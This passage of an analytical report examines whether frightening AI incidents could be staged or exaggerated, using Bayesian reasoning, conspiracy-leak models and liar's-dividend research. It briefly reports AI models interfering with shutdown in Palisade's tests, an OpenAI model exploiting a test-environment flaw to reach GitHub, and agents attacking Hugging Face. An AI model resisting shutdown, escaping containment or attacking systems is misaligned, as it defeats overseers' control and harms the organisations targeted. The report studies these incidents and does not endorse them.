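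Two researchers at Google DeepMind then rebuilt the test. The resistance disappeared when they made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, so they attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions rather than a drive to survive. Palisade responded with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, and small changes in wording greatly changed how often they did so. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the first result but probably not all of the later ones.

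DeepMind's researchers were able to check Palisade's work within weeks and find a weakness in its headline claim because Palisade had described its method and used models that anyone could rent. A campaigner who concealed the prompts would avoid that kind of correction at first, but would have nothing to show a journalist who asked for them.

Neither organisation controlled how others retold its work. A campaign group can spread an inflated version without writing anything false by sharing the headline and leaving out the description of the test.

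### What a campaign group could produce

A campaign group can test public models, collect screenshots and publish the stories of people who say an AI harmed them, but it can't see a developer's logs or run an unreleased model. If it published a shocking transcript from a public model, other people could repeat the test and the provider could look up the account. It would have no evidence to offer for an accusation against an unreleased model.

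The Hugging Face hack shows how much outsiders depend on the developer for information about an incident. Hugging Face suspected a frontier lab, according to Lawfare, but learned which one only because OpenAI checked its own systems, as Ingram explains in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*. Even after OpenAI confessed, other people in the industry lacked basic facts. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had published the exact date of the attack.

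Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 25* that OpenAI could have said nothing and let the intrusion pass as the work of an unknown attacker. A campaign group that accused a developer would face the same silence or a denial. The developer could publish records to refute a false accusation, but it could also deny a true one, which the group would have no way to prove.

The group would then need coverage from journalists, who don't always give the subject much space. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* complains that new findings about the July attack deserved banner headlines but mostly got brief reports, though its writer thinks the subject matters more than almost anything else. Still, if a confirmed attack by hundreds of agents can get only a short article, an unconfirmed claim from protesters would struggle to get any coverage.

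A sympathetic employee could supply the missing access, with the same risk of exposure by colleagues and outside records that any lone insider faces.

### After the real incidents

Calls for a slowdown predate the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. Saunders writes that on 20 July, the day before it admitted the attack, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed earlier failures to contain its models. One model had found a flaw in its test environment in about an hour and used it to open a public request on GitHub. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". A campaigner who believes that has more to gain by demanding disclosure of real incidents than by inventing one.

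By mid-August more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI labs had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories know the technology, and a street protest could not have gathered their signatures. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* mentions the letter in its report on Kaufmyn, who took such statements as a sign that her own warnings were getting through. Altman called the employees' petition "very important" but avoided the word "deceleration", according to reporters' notes collected by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*.

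In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which *AI #185* covers. OpenAI also interrupted some of its training twice because of its own security problems and risks. These steps fall well short of a pause. The companies' halts were partial and temporary, the White House accord contains no agreement to slow down, and President Trump has said he won't put on the brakes.

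A person who believes that AI will kill everyone might seem to have an unlimited reason to lie for a pause. The rule from the market example, that lying pays on average only if the chance of exposure q is below G / (G + L), gives a different answer. Let a pause be worth V. Suppose a hoax raises the chance of a pause by *a* if people believe it and lowers it by *b* if somebody exposes it. Then G is *a*V, L is *b*V, and the rule becomes

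q < a / (a + b).

If a believed hoax adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a pause and an exposed one subtracts 8, a hoax makes a pause more likely only when the chance of exposure is below 20%. That threshold is the same whether the campaigner fears a recession or extinction, because the value they place on a pause cancels out. This calculation leaves out the harm to people who are deceived.

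The answer depends on how much chance of a pause a campaigner thinks there is to lose. For a campaigner who sees none, *b* is close to zero, so almost any gamble looks worthwhile. Real incidents have raised *b* for most campaigners, because an exposed fake would now cast doubt on the Hugging Face evidence, and lowered *a*, because one more story would add little. If a fake now adds half a point and exposure would subtract 15, the limit falls to about 3%.

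The real incidents could instead lower *b* for someone who concludes that governments saw a warning shot and did nothing. Stop AI's proposal argues that criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead". The group applies this argument to sitting in doorways, but a despairing sympathiser could apply it to a hoax.

Campaigners could exaggerate an incident without being that desperate. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people worried about AI, says that the attack caused no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers. It adds that a similar swarm might do far more harm to a bank, a hospital or a government agency. Both statements are reasonable, but the second will spread further if people repeat it without the first.

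## How much does a motive prove?

Governments, rivals, developers, their employees and campaigners could each gain something from a frightening AI incident, whether it was staged or real. After the Hugging Face attack, which the logs of both companies support, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for its models, Hugging Face argued for open models, two congressmen introduced a bill, and campaigners could cite the attack as a warning. At least four parties therefore had a possible motive, although almost certainly nobody staged the attack.

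People usually look for a beneficiary after the consequences are visible. A large event has so many consequences that some will benefit somebody, as the anthrax letters of 2001 benefited the army's vaccine programme.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a motive adds:

odds of staging after the evidence = odds before × Pr(evidence | staged) / Pr(evidence | real).

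How much a motive proves depends on how much more often it turns up in staged cases than in real ones. Suppose that 1 serious claim in 100 is staged, and that a powerful party benefits in 95% of staged cases and 90% of real ones. Among 10,000 claims, 100 are staged and 9,900 are real. A powerful party benefits from 95 of the staged claims and 8,910 of the real ones, so 95 of the 9,005 claims with a beneficiary are staged. Finding a beneficiary therefore raises the probability that a claim is staged from 1% to 1.05%.

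Now suppose independent victim logs match the provider's logs in 5% of staged cases and 90% of real ones. A match leaves about 5 staged claims and 8,019 real ones, so the chance of staging falls to 0.06%. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with the starting assumption that 1 claim in 5 is staged.

| Evidence so far | Starting at 1 in 100 | Starting at 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% |
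| A powerful party benefits | 1.05% | 20.9% |
| A party benefits and the logs match | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| A party benefits and the logs don't match | 9.2% | 71.5% |

All of these inputs are guesses. For the starting chance that a report is staged, the closest thing to a count is the Texas A&M team's 2 contradicted reports out of 253, a little under 1%, though a contradicted report isn't necessarily staged. For an anonymous screenshot from Moltbook, even a starting chance of 1 in 5 may be too low.

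The 5% figure matters most because it depends on whoever staged the incident being unable to write the victim's logs. If a government agency and a friendly developer staged it together, the logs might match in 90% of staged cases too, and a match would then leave the suspicion unchanged. If the logs matched in 50% of staged cases, a match would lower the 1% suspicion only to 0.6% and the 20% suspicion only to 13%. The calculation also treats the motive and the logs as independent evidence, although a party powerful enough to benefit may be powerful enough to arrange the logs.

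People's actions are usually better evidence than what they stood to gain. Suppose somebody bet heavily against the victim's shares the day before the news, and that such bets occur in 10% of staged cases and 0.1% of real ones. If we had put the probability of staging at 1%, the bet would raise it to about 50%.

Motives are more useful for spotting inflation than for spotting staging. Small errors are common in incident reports, and knowing what a writer wants people to believe helps a reader decide which details to check first.

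### How long could a group keep the secret?

When one side controls all the logs, the main remaining danger for it is that somebody talks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how fast this happens. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would need too many people to stay secret. In its corrected form, his formula for the chance that a plot has leaked by time *t* is

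L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds),

where *p* is the chance that one conspirator gives the plot away in a year, by accident or on purpose, and N(s) is the number of conspirators at time *s*. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year, so the square brackets hold the chance that at least one does not. The integral adds this up over time. If the number of conspirators stays the same, the formula becomes

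L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that by the time each one came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half, and he solved the formula for *p*.

| Secret | People he assumed knew | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
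| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a plot of 10 people has a 0.04% chance of leaking within ten years, and a plot of 1,000 people has a 4% chance. At the highest rate, the chances are 2.4% and 89%. A plot of 10 people would probably stay secret at either rate, but the range for 1,000 people is too wide to tell.

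The first version of Grimes's paper contained a mathematical error. It used the number of conspirators at the end of the period for the whole period, so for a group that was dying off, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell over time. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes added the integral that March in his *Correction* (2016). His main results did not change because they assumed groups of constant size.

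The corrected model's results for very large plots still depend on whether it counts in years or weeks, because the expression in square brackets can never exceed 1 per unit of time. Grimes (2016) counted in years and estimated that a plot involving 714,000 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of failing within 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks with practically the same leak rate and estimated 45 weeks for about 887,000 employees. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit, which hardly affects groups of 10 or 1,000.

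The more serious criticism concerns the data. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three examples, guessed how many people knew, and included no small plots and none that stayed secret. A sample of only exposed secrets makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes concedes that this could make his estimate of *p* too high, but thinks his other choices lower it by more. For PRISM, he counted the agency's whole staff as knowing about the programme. If only 300 did, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher.

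He is right about the direction of that error, but nobody can measure the opposite error, because there is no list of the plots that worked. The model is reasonable evidence that bigger plots leak sooner, but poor evidence for any particular percentage. It also covers only leaks from inside. Nickolas Sharp, the Ubiquiti thief, worked alone, so the model would give him almost no chance of exposure in a year, but outside records exposed him within months.

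Grimes also gives every conspirator the same chance of leaking, whatever they might gain or lose by it. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, people have grounds to doubt a theory about a defectible conspiracy if years pass without a defector. An engineer who could prove that an AI developer had invented an attack would have an extraordinary story to sell, but might lose a job and valuable shares and face a lawsuit. Several employees of AI companies took such risks in 2026 to complain about weak monitoring or the dangers of the technology. Their willingness to speak makes it somewhat less likely that a large staged incident remains hidden, but it is only weak evidence against a small one.

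### Calling a true incident fake

Too much suspicion also does harm, because a guilty party can exploit it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this in *Deep Fakes*, when writing about forged recordings. Each exposed hoax about an AI incident would make it easier for a developer to claim that a genuine transcript was forged.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from calling true stories false. Participants read about or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four former politicians. The researchers then showed some of them a made-up reply in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. In most of the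 experiments, the comparison group saw no reply.

Both replies to written reports raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average, which political psychologists would call a small to medium effect. In one experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The replies also raised support among members of the opposing party. They mostly failed against video, where only the reply that blamed opponents helped, and only in one of the two experiments.

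The effect on belief in the scandal itself was less clear. Belief fell from 44% to about 35% in the last experiment, which had the clearest question, but there was no such drop in the earlier experiments when a false claim was compared with silence. Claiming that a story was fake also did not work significantly better than simply denying it. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed, so these results don't show that the technology has made lying more effective. In further work, the same team found that a fact-check could eliminate the benefit of lying.

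A smaller experiment also found an effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 German speakers, mostly students, a real clip of an American politician slurring a speech. The participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politicians who lied above 4 and those who apologised about 3.

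But the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and an apology for appearing drunk at work is close to a confession. The researchers estimate that the belief that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the gap. Much of the rest may be people's reaction to the admission.

These experiments concern politicians, and nobody seems to have repeated them with AI companies. If the results carry over, developers have some reason to claim an incident was faked, because the main evidence is a text transcript. Photographs of physical damage would be harder to dismiss, but an agent's break-in seldom causes such damage.

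A denial can also be useful in court even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on international criminal trials, describes a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by suggesting that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the challenge has procedural value for the defence. A developer facing a lawsuit could likewise make the other side spend months proving that a log is authentic.

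Digital signatures can reduce the dividend, but they shift some of it to recordings that remain unsigned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures the dividend as the chance people would give, based on what else they know, that a genuine but unsigned recording is fake. Suppose that 5 recordings in 100 are fake and none is signed, so each has a 5% chance of being fake. If the makers of genuine recordings start signing 90% of them, the unsigned remainder consists of 9.5 genuine recordings and 5 fakes, and the chance rises to 34%. Signed logs would protect a hospital with a modern system, but a victim who could not afford one would be harder to believe. A signature also proves only who issued a log and that nobody has altered it since, so a developer could sign a transcript it had invented.

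### The false flag predicted for 2026

A false flag is an attack that one party carries out and blames on another. On 5 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Health Impact News (2026) published an article asking whether a "rogue AI" false flag was coming. The writer made a "soft prediction" that one would occur before the end of the year and allegedly cause deaths or "massive financial losses". The writer expected calls to regulate AI to follow, and claimed the real purpose of the resulting rules would be to control the public. The article offers no evidence that anybody was planning such an event, so it shows only that the claim was circulating.

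By late November, none of the year's well-documented incidents fit the prediction, though its deadline was still a few weeks away. The Hugging Face attack came before the prediction and did limited damage. The later disclosures, such as the Medicare breach and the false murder tip in Philadelphia, involved no deaths and no losses on the predicted scale, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone staged them.

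However, a disaster in December would not by itself confirm the prediction. A real accident would also lead to deaths, financial losses and demands for regulation, so these would hardly change the odds that the disaster was staged. The article names no evidence that would distinguish a staged disaster from a real one, such as victim logs that contradict the official story or a participant who confesses. Its readers may therefore take any serious AI accident as proof of the plot. President Trump's remarks that AI warnings are a "hoax" could have a similar effect on a much larger audience.

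### Acting on a fake, or ignoring the real thing

A government or company that hears of an incident can make the mistake of acting on a false claim or of dismissing a true one. Chesney and Citron list distorted policy debates, damaged national security and disrupted international relations among the harms that fakes can do when people believe them. Ubiquiti's shareholders made the first mistake when they believed Sharp, and OpenAI's executives came close to the second when they overrode the employees who had warned them about monitoring. Doubt can be dangerous in politics too. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

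Let *s* be the chance that an incident is staged, F the cost of acting on a false one, and R the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting is the cheaper mistake to risk when

s × F < (1 − s) × R.

If the chance of staging is 20.9%, as in the table, acting on the claim is better unless F, the harm from acting on a false claim, is more than about 3.8 times R, the harm from ignoring a real incident. At 1.05%, F would have to be 94 times R before ignoring the claim was better. Even after a mismatch in the logs has raised the chance of staging to 71.5%, acting is still better if R is more than 2.5 times F. So a person can think a claim is probably false and still be right to act on it.

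What officials should do depends on how much harm a response would cause if the alarm were false, which varies enormously between responses. Cutting an agent's access for two days would do little harm, and the owner can reverse it. Seizing a developer or retaliating against a foreign state would do great harm and might be impossible to undo, so an official should want matching logs from someone independent first. A new licensing law falls in between, and Congress could give it an expiry date in case the story behind it proves false. People who have acted on a false alarm will also be slower to act on the next alarm.

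Waiting for proof is also risky, because provider logs expire. An official who dismisses a strange claim in the first week may find that nobody can check it by the sixth. Asking the provider, the victim and any cloud host to preserve their records is worthwhile even if the claim will probably turn out to be a hoax, because it takes only some storage and a few hours of lawyers' time.
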